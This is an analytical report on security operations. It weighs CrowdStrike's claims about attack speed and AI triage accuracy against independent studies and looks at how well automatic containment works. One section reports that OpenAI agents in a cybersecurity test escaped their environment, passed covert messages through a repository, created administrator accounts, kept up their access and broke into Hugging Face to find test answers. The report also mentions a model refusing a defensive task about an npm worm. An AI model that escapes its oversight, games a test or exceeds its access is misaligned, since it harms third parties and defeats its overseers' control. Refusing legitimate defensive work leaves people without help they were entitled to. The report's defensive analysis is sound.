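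On 29 April 2026, a researcher published code for exploiting CopyFail, a flaw in Linux. Just over 20 hours later, CrowdStrike saw UMBRAL BISON, a group linked to Belarus, use the code against a Ukrainian government body. The group had made only small changes to the code's formatting and how it ran, probably to avoid detection, and had kept its function the same. In an earlier case, two China-linked groups attacked within 24 hours of the disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software. CrowdStrike attributes this speed to groups that watch for disclosures and prepare their tools in advance.

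The 48-hour pattern also predates the newest AI models, and without a comparable percentage for earlier years, the figure doesn't show an acceleration. AI may have a greater effect earlier, when vulnerabilities are discovered. Researchers reportedly found CopyFail with AI's help, and more discoveries mean that more code is published and defenders have to hurry more often.

CrowdStrike's account of how SNARKY SPIDER steals data in under five minutes does not involve AI. The group directs employees to a fake login page during a phone call, then downloads files by hand. A similar group, CORDIAL SPIDER, downloads them with what is probably its own Python script, which is automation but not AI. The four-minute theft attempt at the law firm in 2025 also began with a phone call.

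A third August figure comes from CrowdStrike's threat hunters, who found that AI agents set off 2.5 times as many leads, or signs of possible trouble, as people did. This isn't a count of AI attacks, because a programmer's coding assistant can set off a lead by running a script that looks suspicious. The press release lists the figure under a heading about attackers' use of AI, but says only that it gives security teams more activity to investigate, arriving faster. CrowdStrike's blog explains that customers' own adoption of AI is producing more signals, which makes malicious activity harder to distinguish from expected AI activity. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) likewise describes agents on corporate computers.

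CrowdStrike counted only about 4% more intrusions in the year to June 2026, after a rise of 27% the year before. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that earlier editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, while this one adds automated attacks. If CrowdStrike did not recalculate the earlier year the same way, the real growth was below 4%. CrowdStrike argues that attackers are putting more effort into complex campaigns. AI could still have made each intrusion faster without greatly increasing their number.

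The strongest evidence came in September, when Meyers described an agent used by VAULT PANDA, one of the China-linked groups behind the React2Shell attacks. Nicole quotes him as saying that it ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes while CrowdStrike watched it "learn in real time". That is about one command every three seconds. An ordinary script can run commands faster but can't read an unexpected result and choose a different next step, and a person couldn't do that every three seconds for an hour. The agent in Argentina showed the same ability to adapt when it changed tactics 29 seconds after a security control blocked it.

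AI clearly contributed to the speed of these intrusions, which also seem to be becoming more common. Meyers said CrowdStrike had tracked 26 "agentic adversaries" in 30 days, more than in the whole year before, and that one of them, REVENANT SPIDER, showed that AI agents were being used in ransomware operations. He said this at CrowdStrike's own conference, in an interview for a paid media partner of the event. Even if all 26 are among the more than 290 groups CrowdStrike has named, they make up about one in eleven. Meyers gave no average breakout time for them, so the interview doesn't support Kurtz's broader claim that breakout time is over.

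All of this also came after the drop it might explain. The 29-minute average is for 2025, when, according to CrowdStrike, agent-run attacks were not yet common. If agents are now changing how criminals work, the effect should appear in the 2026 average.

### How much credit AI deserves

AI probably reduced the average breakout time by some minutes in 2025, but the evidence doesn't support attributing most of the fall since 2021 to AI. Of that 69-minute fall, 50 minutes had occurred by the end of 2024. The earlier trend leaves about 9 of the 19 minutes lost in 2025 unexplained.

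Another rough limit comes from how many attackers use AI. ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) describes an IBM study in which attackers used AI in one in four data breaches. Suppose the same share applied to CrowdStrike's intrusions, and that the other three-quarters still took 48 minutes on average. Even if every intruder with AI had broken out instantly, the overall average would have been:

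**0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 0 = 36 minutes**

AI would then explain at most 12 of the 19 minutes, and realistically fewer, since no breakout is instant. The limit would be higher if the intruders who took up AI had previously been slower than average, or if investigators often miss AI use. They could miss it because a chatbot on the attacker's computer leaves no trace on the victim's. With those reservations, AI probably contributed between almost nothing and about ten minutes in 2025. More privileged accounts, closer cooperation between criminals and more phone calls could account for the rest.

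CrowdStrike could narrow this range by comparing groups before and after they adopted AI with groups that didn't adopt it:

**effect of AI = change among groups that adopted AI − change among the others**

Suppose the average breakout time fell from 50 minutes to 25 for attackers that adopted AI, and from 46 to 33 for those that didn't. Something other than AI would have sped up both groups by about 13 minutes, and AI could explain the other 12 minutes of the first group's drop. CrowdStrike could start with PUNK SPIDER, which had about 85 intrusions in one year and 198 in the next, and compare the intrusions where it found AI-written scripts with those where it didn't.

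The comparison would need a record of whether the intruder used AI between entry and breakout, since an AI-written phishing email comes before entry and doesn't affect breakout time. It would also have to separate intruders who arrived with an administrator's account from those who didn't, because speed gained from a stolen password could otherwise be attributed to AI.

The data should also include intrusions that defenders stopped on the first machine. If a SOC isolates a laptop after 20 minutes, the intruder's exact breakout time is unknown, but it would have been more than 20 minutes. Survival analysis can use such partial records, as medical researchers do for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Applying it to breakout times would help separate the effect of faster attackers from that of better defenders.

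## How accurate and fast AI triage and investigation are

AI agents help defenders only if they reach the right verdict before the intruder moves to other systems. CrowdStrike advertises high figures for accuracy and speed, but its footnotes show that several of them measure something narrower than they seem to.

### CrowdStrike's figures

| Claim | Published in | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotte AI's triage is over 98% accurate | 2025 data sheet | Share of its decisions that match those of CrowdStrike's own analysts |
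| It saves more than 40 hours a week | 2025 data sheet | Average number of alerts it triages, multiplied by an estimated five minutes each |
| Its chat gives answers 75% faster | 2025 data sheet | Survey of early adopters |
| Investigations are up to 5 times faster | Agentic MDR launch, March 2026 | Average agent investigation (8.5 minutes) against the longest human one (48 minutes) |
| Triage accuracy is more than 3 times higher | Agentic MDR launch, March 2026 | Number of alerts a new model confidently calls benign, against the current model |
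| SafeMind detects 29% more, fixes problems 6 times faster and costs 99% less | SafeMind launch, September 2026 | Comparison with "leading frontier models and open-source baselines" |

Agreement with experienced analysts is a reasonable test of triage, but it can't reveal the analysts' own mistakes. If they miss one attack in ten, an agent that copies them perfectly scores 100% while missing the same attacks, and an agent that catches one of those attacks is marked wrong for it.

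The 40 hours in CrowdStrike's data sheet correspond to 480 alerts a week at five minutes each. The saving is that large only if an analyst would otherwise have opened every alert and now spends no time on any. Most teams in Prophet Security's survey had a person check every verdict, and if each check took two minutes, CrowdStrike's figure would fall to 24 hours.

CrowdStrike's "up to 5x faster" compares the agents' average time with the longest human times. CrowdStrike gives no average for the human investigations in that test. If the human average was 20 minutes, the agents were 2.4 times as fast. The triage accuracy figure is based on the number of confident verdicts, whether or not they are correct. A model that confidently closes 300 alerts where the old one closed 100 would triple this figure, even if it were wrong more often.

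CrowdStrike doesn't name the models it compared with SafeMind or the test set, and it gives no sample size. The 29% is also ambiguous. If the other models caught 60 of 100 attacks, SafeMind caught 77 if CrowdStrike means percent, or 89 if it means percentage points. The 99% saving is relative to the cost of running other models, not the cost of paying analysts. In *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*, Futurum Group analyst Montenegro (2026) notes that the cost and detection figures come from CrowdStrike's own evaluations. Montenegro still considers specialized models a defensible bet because CrowdStrike has years of breach data to train them on.

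### Speed compared with breakout time

The 8.5-minute average investigation time is the most useful of these numbers because it can be checked against the earlier timing condition. It leaves about 20 minutes of the 29-minute average for detection, triage and containment. The 48-minute human investigation would exceed that average even if the other steps took no time.

Agents that need 8.5 minutes are far too slow for the 27-second record and too slow for SNARKY SPIDER's data theft in under five minutes. Most intrusions are probably slower than these. In the earlier example, four intruders break out after 5, 10, 15 and 86 minutes. If detection and containment take one minute each, a SOC whose agents need 8.5 minutes responds after 10.5 minutes and stops two of the four. A team that always needs 25 minutes stops one.

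A first verdict takes much less time than a full investigation. In two academic tests described below, AI models took one to thirteen seconds per alert. A SOC could isolate a laptop based on the triage verdict and investigate afterward, which might stop even a very fast intruder in time. But it would then be acting on the quick verdict alone, so the accuracy of that verdict matters a great deal.

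### What 98% means when attacks are rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks. A program that labels every alert benign is 99% accurate but misses all 100 attacks.

A system that is right 98% of the time on both attacks and harmless alerts does far better, despite its lower accuracy:

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Harmless alerts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
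| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

**share of escalated alerts that are real = 98 / (98 + 198) ≈ 33%**

Two-thirds of the system's alarms are false, but it has missed only two attacks and cut the number of alerts analysts must examine from 10,000 to 296. Most SOCs would be very happy with that, but a system that missed all 100 attacks and raised 100 false alarms would also be 98% accurate. A buyer needs to know both the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless alerts escalated, which CrowdStrike's 98% doesn't separate.

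The same arithmetic applies to the 98% precision at which analysts would accept automatic closure. If only 1% of alerts are real, closing every alert meets that standard, because 99% of the closed alerts would be harmless. The target is meaningful only where more than 2% of alerts are real, so a SOC with rarer attacks needs a much stricter one. In the table, 99.98% of closed alerts are harmless.

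Attacks can be rare among the detection leads a security team receives. According to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*, CrowdStrike's threat hunters receive more than 14 million leads a day and send customers more than 36,000 notifications a year. That is about one notification for every 142,000 leads. A system that wrongly escalated 2% of the leads would raise 280,000 false alarms a day, compared with the roughly 100 notifications CrowdStrike sends daily.

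These odds don't apply to Charlotte AI, because it triages detections, which other software has already filtered. Many leads can also belong to one intrusion. Within four days of React2Shell's disclosure, for example, the hunters had more than 800 leads from just over 80 victims. The share of real attacks differs at every step from lead to notification, so accuracy measured at one step doesn't hold at another.

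The share of alarms that are real can also fall over time, for example as employees' AI agents set off more harmless alerts. If the harmless alerts in the example doubled while attacks stayed at 100, the same system would raise 396 false alarms, and that share would be only a fifth.

### Independent tests of triage

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents separate attacks from harmless alerts when the agents have to find the evidence themselves. The researchers, from two American universities and Google, replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network through a working SIEM. Each agent received one alert at a time and could search the logs before deciding whether to close or escalate the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to attacks.

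Five common designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, missed between 40% and 70% of the attacks. The simplest design, which made up to three searches and then decided, performed best. Its accuracy across all alerts, calculated from its scores, was about 93%, but it missed 91 of the 225 attacks.

The logs show that the agents failed partly because they tended to treat an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless, when it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. One design closed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, but 30% when at least one did. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions during its review but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

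Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent system with separate roles:

1. A strategist decides what to search for and commits to a verdict with its evidence.
2. An adversary, which can't see the strategist's reasoning, challenges the verdict.
3. A judge decides between them, or asks for more evidence. It requires stronger grounds for closing an alert than the other designs did.

This system missed 3.1% of the attacks and escalated 1.2% of the harmless alerts. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. At that price, the SANS Institute's mid-sized organization could triage all 4,500 of its daily alerts for about $490. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did as well as GPT-4.1 on a subset of the alerts, so the system's design seems to matter at least as much as the size of the model.

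The test was narrow, though. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of noisy scanning against a web server. Of those five, the system missed all three from another kind of scanning and one of the two in which the intruder gained higher privileges. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, it missed one of about 20. These results are promising for noisy attacks but give little evidence about an intruder who logs in with an administrator's password.

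In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents for incident response, the agent caught 97.1% of 475 real attacks but cleared only 73.4% of 319 false alarms. The paper estimates that human analysts under time pressure catch 85–90% of attacks and clear 70–80% of false alarms. These estimates come from general security operations center data, not from analysts working on the same cases, so the agent's advantage is uncertain.

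The results are easier to compare at the same rate of real attacks:

| System | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Share of escalated alerts that are real, if 1 alert in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three-role system of Tsegai and colleagues | 3.1% | 1.2% | 45% |
| The agent in *SIR-Bench* | 2.9% | 26.6% | 4% |
| Human analysts, as estimated in *SIR-Bench* | 10–15% | 20–30% | 3–4% |

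Both agents miss about 3% of attacks, but one would leave analysts with about 210 alerts out of 10,000 and the other with more than 2,700. A buyer therefore learns little from a detection rate alone. The cases differ, so the table doesn't prove that one agent is better.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested language models as filters for alerts from an existing detection system. Canale simulated a large technology company with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. In a two-day run, the detection software found 39 of 73 attacks and raised about 33 false alarms a day. Google's Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to about three a day, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks, and a smaller Gemini model closed every alert for 17.

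Canale got much better results by limiting which alerts the model could close. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only with at least 90% confidence. The detection software also did more to link related events before passing them to the model. Over three simulated periods, this system found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 wrongly closed none of the other 25, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new periods, it wrongly closed 4 of 23.

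This is fairly good evidence for the principle behind CrowdStrike's bounded autonomy, although it comes from a single author's simulation and doesn't test CrowdStrike's product. The limits worked mainly by keeping most attacks away from the model. They couldn't help with attacks that never raised an alert, and the system detected only 17% of attacks of the types Canale had left out when tuning it.

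Unfamiliar attacks caused trouble in training too. Canale trained a small model with reinforcement learning, and in all six runs it became more likely to close alerts about attacks of types it hadn't seen. It wrongly closed 43–86% of them, compared with 36% before. One possible reason is that the rewards made closing an alert worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. The simpler reward that CrowdStrike's researchers used, 1 or 0, has a similar effect. If *p* is the probability of an attack, then:

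**expected reward for "benign" = 1 − p**

**expected reward for "malicious" = p**

"Benign" is more likely to be the correct label whenever the probability of an attack is below 50%, but missing an attack usually costs a company far more than a false alarm. Requiring high confidence before labeling an alert benign can correct for this, provided the confidence scores are also reliable on new kinds of attack. Customers should ask CrowdStrike for results on attacks it left out of the training data.

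A company doesn't have to wait for a perfect agent. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* ("AI investigator in the monitoring center"; Antipov, 2026) cites a Vectra AI survey in which organizations estimated that they received nearly 3,000 alerts a day and left 63% unaddressed. Even an agent that misses 40% of attacks is better than leaving those alerts unaddressed. But the same agent is dangerous when it closes alerts that a person would have read.

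### Investigating a whole case

An investigation is harder than triage because the agent has to answer many connected questions, and one wrong answer can leave the intruder a way back in.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) shows how errors add up over a case. It tested models on 25 incident-analysis scenarios with 229 questions, or about nine per scenario. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 82% of the questions correctly but got every answer right in only 8 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 81% correctly and got every answer right in 5. If each answer had an independent 82% chance of being right, a model would get all nine right about 17% of the time (0.82⁹), or in about 4 of 25 scenarios. Claude did better, probably because its mistakes clustered in the hard scenarios.

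CrowdStrike worked with Meta on another of these tests, *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025). It has 609 multiple-choice questions about records of malware running in a protected environment and 588 about reports on attackers. Models answered 23–34% of the malware questions correctly and 43–53% of the others. A question could have several right answers, and to get it right a model had to select all of them and nothing else. Random guessing would score below 2% on either part.

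Those scores come from models released before GPT-5 and Claude 4, and newer ones would probably do better. The test doesn't cover triage, and Deason and colleagues warn against reading the scores as predictions of accuracy in a real company. CrowdStrike deserves some credit for publishing results that were unflattering to the kind of technology it sells.

Multiple-choice questions also give the model its evidence. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an analyst's job. It has 7,542 questions and 57 tables of logs from a test environment in Microsoft's cloud. To answer each question, an agent has to query the tables and follow a chain of evidence. For instance, it may start from one suspicious item and have to find another several steps away.

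A capable model may also refuse the work. *SecRespond* (2026) tested how agents respond after a break-in. Claude Opus 4.7 declined on safety grounds every time it received a case involving a worm in the npm software library, and it produced no report, although the task was defensive. A SOC that relies on one general-purpose model therefore needs a fallback, which is a practical argument for specialized models such as CrowdStrike's.

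### Analysts working with AI

Most companies keep a person involved, so how well analysts and AI perform together matters more to them than how either performs alone. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reviews the evidence on speed. In one randomized trial, security analysts with AI worked 22–26% faster, although experts were about 26% slower on one response task. A study of live operations linked AI to a roughly 30% shorter average time to resolve an incident. These gains are useful but much smaller than the advertised fivefold gain. Cutting a 40-minute investigation by a quarter still leaves 30 minutes, just over the average breakout time.

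Microsoft ran the most informative trial of accuracy, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In it, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided, with the emails in random order. A second group saw the AI agent's verdicts and reasoning, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the top. A third group got the emails in the same order as the second but didn't know that AI was involved.

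The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. For an attack that the agent was to get wrong, Bono changed the verdict to benign and added a plausible explanation. Analysts in the AI group knew that about 95% of benign verdicts and 80% of malicious ones were correct. The analysts then made these mistakes:

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' mistake | With AI | Unaided |
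|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly called malicious | Missed it | 12% | 18% |
| Attack, wrongly called benign | Missed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, correctly called benign | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |

When the agent wrongly called an attack benign, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 2.7 times as often as those who worked unaided. This is probably the source of a claim in Antipov's article that analysts told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks. The increase applies only to attacks that the AI got wrong, not to attacks overall. Part of the gap could also come from the order of the emails, since the unaided group didn't see the likely attacks first.

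The overall effect depends on how often the agent is wrong. If it recognizes 80 of 100 attacks, then by the percentages in the table, analysts who saw its verdicts would miss about 10 of those 80 and 9 of the other 20, or 19 in all. Unaided analysts would miss about 18, so the agent would make little difference. With a more accurate agent, analysts should miss fewer attacks than they would unaided, although the difference between 12% missed with correct verdicts and 18% missed unaided was small enough to be chance.

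Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labeling task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. Both conditions are likely in a busy SOC that has just bought an AI product. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), SOC staff ranked overreliance as a greater concern than AI inventing facts.

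Since analysts mostly agree with the agent's benign verdicts, Bono recommends letting it close the emails it judges benign so that analysts see only the rest. This produces the trial's headline result, that analysts with AI found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. When the agent was right only 80% of the time and the queue held more attacks, they found 3.1 times as many. Most of that gain came from removing harmless emails from the queue, not from the agent's explanations.

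But the reviewing analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly dismissed. If the agent dismisses 20 of 100 attacks, closing those emails automatically would miss about 11 that a person would have found, which is a serious loss. The case for review is weaker with the 98% system from the earlier example. Analysts would have to spend more than 800 hours, at five minutes per alert, reviewing 9,704 closed alerts to find about one of the two missed attacks.

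The trial is also relevant to the case for human approval before containment, which the NCSC's Dave Chismon favors. An analyst who approves containment is reviewing a malicious verdict, and the AI's malicious verdicts didn't clearly make analysts in the trial less careful. They accepted 54% of its false alarms, while unaided analysts wrongly flagged 48% of the same emails. Their review still stopped less than half of the agent's false alarms, though analysts might take more care before disconnecting a server than before labeling an email. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* describes an extension of the same agent to some identity and cloud alerts, which the trial didn't cover.

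Approval also gives analysts a chance to overrule the AI when it is right. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this with analysts who recognize 90% of the attacks they review. The automated system detects 98.4% of attacks, so if every alert has to pass an analyst as well:

**final detection = 0.984 × 0.90 ≈ 0.89**

Going from minimal to full review cuts the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also lowers detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. In the model, analysts are equally good whatever the AI concludes, which Bono's results contradict. Human approval is therefore a good way to prevent unnecessary containment, but it lets some real attacks through. It doesn't help when the AI has already closed the alert for a real attack, because nobody receives a request to approve.

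Customers who automate closures should check a random sample of closed alerts, but such a check is unlikely to catch rare misses. A sample of 500 from the 9,704 closed alerts has only about a one in ten chance of including at least one of the two missed attacks. A better check is to plant known attacks among the alerts, as Bono did, and count how many the agent closes. A SOC can do this during the attack exercises that CrowdStrike already recommends.

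## Whether automatic containment limits damage

Identifying an intrusion quickly and correctly prevents damage only if containment then cuts the intruder off. Containment must also do less harm than the intruder would have done, which is easy on a laptop but hard on a server that hospital staff check before giving patients their drugs.

### What each action stops

Defenders have four main ways to contain an intrusion:

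| Action | Takes effect | How to reverse it | Disruption if the alert is false | What the intruder may still have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Within seconds, if it is online | One command | One person's work for a laptop, everyone who depends on it for a server | Stolen accounts, other machines |
| Disable an account | At once for new logins, up to hours for existing ones | Enable it again | One person, or every program that uses the account | Other accounts |
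| Revoke sessions | From seconds to about an hour, depending on the application | Log in again | A minute or two | The password, if they stole it |
| Block traffic to an address or service | Seconds to minutes | Remove the rule | Everyone who uses that address or service | Other routes out |

Accounts that programs use are especially awkward to disable. If a SOC locks the payroll system's account, payroll stops, and nobody may remember what else used that account.

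Disabling an account also may not end an intruder's access immediately. A Windows network gives each logged-in user tickets that prove their identity to file servers and other services, and by default a ticket can last ten hours. An intruder who already holds one may be able to keep using it after the SOC has disabled the account.

Microsoft's security software avoids this problem by blocking the account on each device. According to gHacks' *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Automatic Attack Disruption promises an end of ransomware*, it can keep even the most privileged user off every device in the organization. However, devices without the software will still accept the ticket.

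Microsoft (2025) advises companies to ask, before any breach, how fast they can isolate a system or revoke credentials. Companies can measure this in a drill, provided they time it until a test user's open session stops working, not just until someone clicks the button.

### Microsoft's results

Microsoft has offered automatic containment since November 2022 under the name automatic attack disruption. Microsoft says the system combines signals from accounts, computers, email and SaaS applications to act with high confidence. When the system recognizes ransomware, it cuts off the machine spreading the ransomware and disables the compromised account. It doesn't wait for a person because analysts have less than 20 minutes to stop ransomware once an attacker starts deploying it, according to D365Hub's *Automatic disruption of ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender*, a copy of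 a Microsoft text.

The published results are good. Cyber Security News reports that the system stops ransomware in three minutes on average, well within those 20 minutes. According to gHacks, Microsoft claims that it prevented 91% of encryption attempts. But that figure comes from a preview limited to a handful of selected customers, and it doesn't measure how many of those attempts other defenses would have stopped.

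A broader figure covers Microsoft's customers up to 2024. Over two years, the share of ransomware attacks that reached the encryption stage fell threefold, and a Microsoft spokesperson gave automatic disruption part of the credit, according to Tech.co's *Ransomware Attacks Tripled for Microsoft Customers Last Year*. The article's title gives a reason for caution. If the number of attacks triples while the share that succeeds falls to a third, just as many companies end up with encrypted files:

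**3 × 1/3 = 1**

The two changes cover different periods, so this is only a rough check. Still, the share could have fallen partly because attackers made many more weak attempts.

Individual cases show how much damage early containment can prevent. Microsoft's *Improving AI-based defenses to disrupt human-operated ransomware* (2022) describes a 2022 attack that the company's software identified when the intruders had encrypted files on 3.9% of the organization's devices. In a company with 3,000 computers, that would be 117 machines, enough to disrupt the business but not close it, unless they included the servers that everyone needs.

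Microsoft also describes an attack on a manufacturer by a group using Akira ransomware. The system contained the first account after the intruders tried to collect passwords from many computers at once, but they then obtained a domain administrator's account and continued the attack. Automatic containment still helped stop the attack from spreading widely.

None of these figures counts the legitimate accounts and machines the system cut off by mistake. Without that number, a buyer can't tell whether the system is accurate or just quick to act. Microsoft could test this by randomly assigning customers who agree to take part to either automatic containment or containment after approval. It could then compare how many devices attackers encrypted in each group and how many employees lost access by mistake.

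Time savings alone are weaker evidence that automatic containment limits damage. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* reports that a system of AI agents at a large telecom operator cut average detection and response times by 40%. If an intruder reaches the customer database after ten minutes, cutting the response from 50 minutes to 30 is still too slow to prevent it.

### The law firm: every minute counted

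CrowdStrike's timeline of the CHATTY SPIDER theft makes it possible to estimate what faster containment would have saved. The upload to Google Drive began 4 minutes and 3 seconds after the caller gained access to the workstation, and the timeline shows it continuing until 1 hour, 25 minutes and 45 seconds. If data left at a steady rate, the share gone by minute *t* was:

**share uploaded ≈ (t − 4.05) / 81.7**

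| Workstation isolated after | Share of the upload already gone |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1% |
| 10 minutes | 7% |
| 30 minutes | 32% |
| 60 minutes | 68% |

A thief probably takes the most valuable folders first, so the real loss in the early minutes may be larger. CrowdStrike doesn't say when its threat hunters spotted the upload or how much data had left by then. Even so, automatic isolation could have helped a great deal here. It would have ended both the upload and the caller's remote-help session, and interrupted only the employee on the call.

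The firewall blocked the first attempt without needing a verdict or an analyst, because a rule already prohibited the file-transfer program's connection. It didn't block Google Drive, which many firms use for work. Blocking Google Drive for everyone during the attack would also have stopped the theft, but it would have caused far more disruption than isolating one workstation.

### The help-desk call: little to isolate

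In the SCATTERED SPIDER case, the intruders touched only one managed endpoint (a machine with a security sensor) in three hours. EDR could have isolated that machine within seconds of an alert, but the intruders would still have had two accounts, the password to the virtual-machine console, and a virtual machine with no sensor.

Microsoft's spokesperson told Tech.co that in more than 90% of ransomware cases that reached the ransom stage, the attacker had used unmanaged devices, either to get in or to encrypt files remotely. A faster response on machines that already have sensors doesn't help much with machines that lack them.

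Automatic containment of accounts would have had more evidence to act on. A password reset by phone, followed by a login and a search for descriptions of the network, is suspicious enough to justify ending the session and calling the employee back on a known number. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how the intruders got the second account, so it's unclear whether locking the first within an hour would have stopped them.

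The next good opportunity for containment came when the intruders shut down the virtual machine hosting the domain controller so they could detach its disk. Administrators rarely do this without planning it, so a rule that suspends the account responsible would seldom fire by mistake. A delay of a few minutes at this point could matter more than an hour's delay earlier, because once the intruders had copied the password database, the company had to treat every password in the domain as stolen, which made containment much more work.

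### Hugging Face: an alert on a Saturday

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into the company's systems to look for the answers. The times below come from the incident report by OpenAI and from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026):

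| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | The agents obtain secrets from a Hugging Face server |
| 16:07 | They run their own commands on a server |
| 19:53 | They have full control of one machine |
| 22:43 | They have administrator access to several clusters, or groups of servers |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team cut network access |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the language models that triage the company's telemetry with detecting the attack by connecting signals that looked minor on their own. According to noze, several security tools, including the SIEM, had produced signals, but the system did not link them or raise their severity as it should have during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the models connected the signals late.

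The signals also did not trigger an urgent page to anyone. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

Paging someone on Saturday afternoon could have changed the outcome without any faster AI. If the system had paged someone at 16:30, about 20 minutes after the first commands, that person would have had more than six hours before the agents gained administrator access to several clusters. CrowdStrike's slowest human investigation took 48 minutes, less than a seventh of that time. The agents carried out thousands of actions faster than any person could, but they needed most of a day to get from the first stolen secrets to broad control.

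Automatic containment would have been useful here too, because the server processed datasets from strangers and isolating it on a false alert would only have delayed some jobs. But isolating a single server would not have been enough for long. By Saturday evening the agents were running on eleven machines and had a signing key that let them make new valid tokens. Defenders would have had to cut off the whole group, replace the key and revoke the stolen tokens.

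### Whether luck spared Hugging Face

Alspach reports that Kurtz told CrowdStrike's September conference that "the company was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense". Kurtz argued that the agents were trying to pass a test, and that an attacker who wanted to do damage would have done it.

He is right about most of the 39 hours between when the agents gained administrator access and when the security team cut them off. A ransomware group with the same access could have encrypted or deleted a lot in that time. The agents mainly took what might help with their test. Noze lists five datasets of solutions to cybersecurity challenges, and OpenAI adds four private code repositories and some credentials. The agents read an internal database but did not change it, and network records rule out a bulk copy.

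On the last day, though, the agents were still copying data and trying to keep their access, and their activity ended after the security team cut the network connection. Some ordinary access limits also held. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's systems refused one agent's attempts to read a wider set of credentials. The defense ended the intrusion, but too late to be a major reason the damage was limited.

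Kurtz also concluded that "the attackers had frontier AI, and the defenders didn't". This fits the later investigation, when commercial models refused to help, better than it fits the delay in containing the attack. Hugging Face already used language models for triage. A stronger model might have raised the severity sooner, but Kurtz said the tools detected the activity and failed to page the administrators. A paging rule costs much less than a new AI system, and CrowdStrike launched SafeMind the same day, so Kurtz had a commercial reason to prefer the more expensive remedy. He may also have known more than most outsiders, since OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to advise on its investigation.

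### People who saw the alert and waited

OpenAI had chances to contain its agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using a software repository to pass messages and move around the network. The on-call staff let the test continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) adds that another internal team had seen similar behavior a month earlier.

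On 5 July, after the repository failed, responders found that the agents had taken it over. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. OpenAI resumed the tests with the same models on 7 July, and within the first few minutes of 8 July the agents had reached the internet again by another route.

Faster triage wouldn't have fixed either decision, because both times the responders already knew that the activity was real. They had no rule requiring them to stop the tests. Under OpenAI's new rule, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

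Under this rule, when people are unsure about a test, it stops unless someone can show that it's safe. Under the old practice, it kept running until someone had a good enough reason to stop it. The new rule does little harm in a research lab, where a false alarm delays an experiment, but a bank would soon drop it if it had to pause its payment system after every unresolved alert.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably true, but the June alert also came in time, and the tests continued.

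When OpenAI did act, in the first hours of 20 July, its responders quickly removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the models had used for messages. By then Hugging Face had cleaned up on its own. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

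### When the defender causes the outage

Security software has a long record of fast mistakes. In April 2010, a McAfee antivirus update misidentified a core part of Windows XP as a virus and quarantined it. Computers in many organizations lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. In Yovanovich's tests, the agent that recommended blocking cmd.exe on every machine came close to the same kind of mistake.

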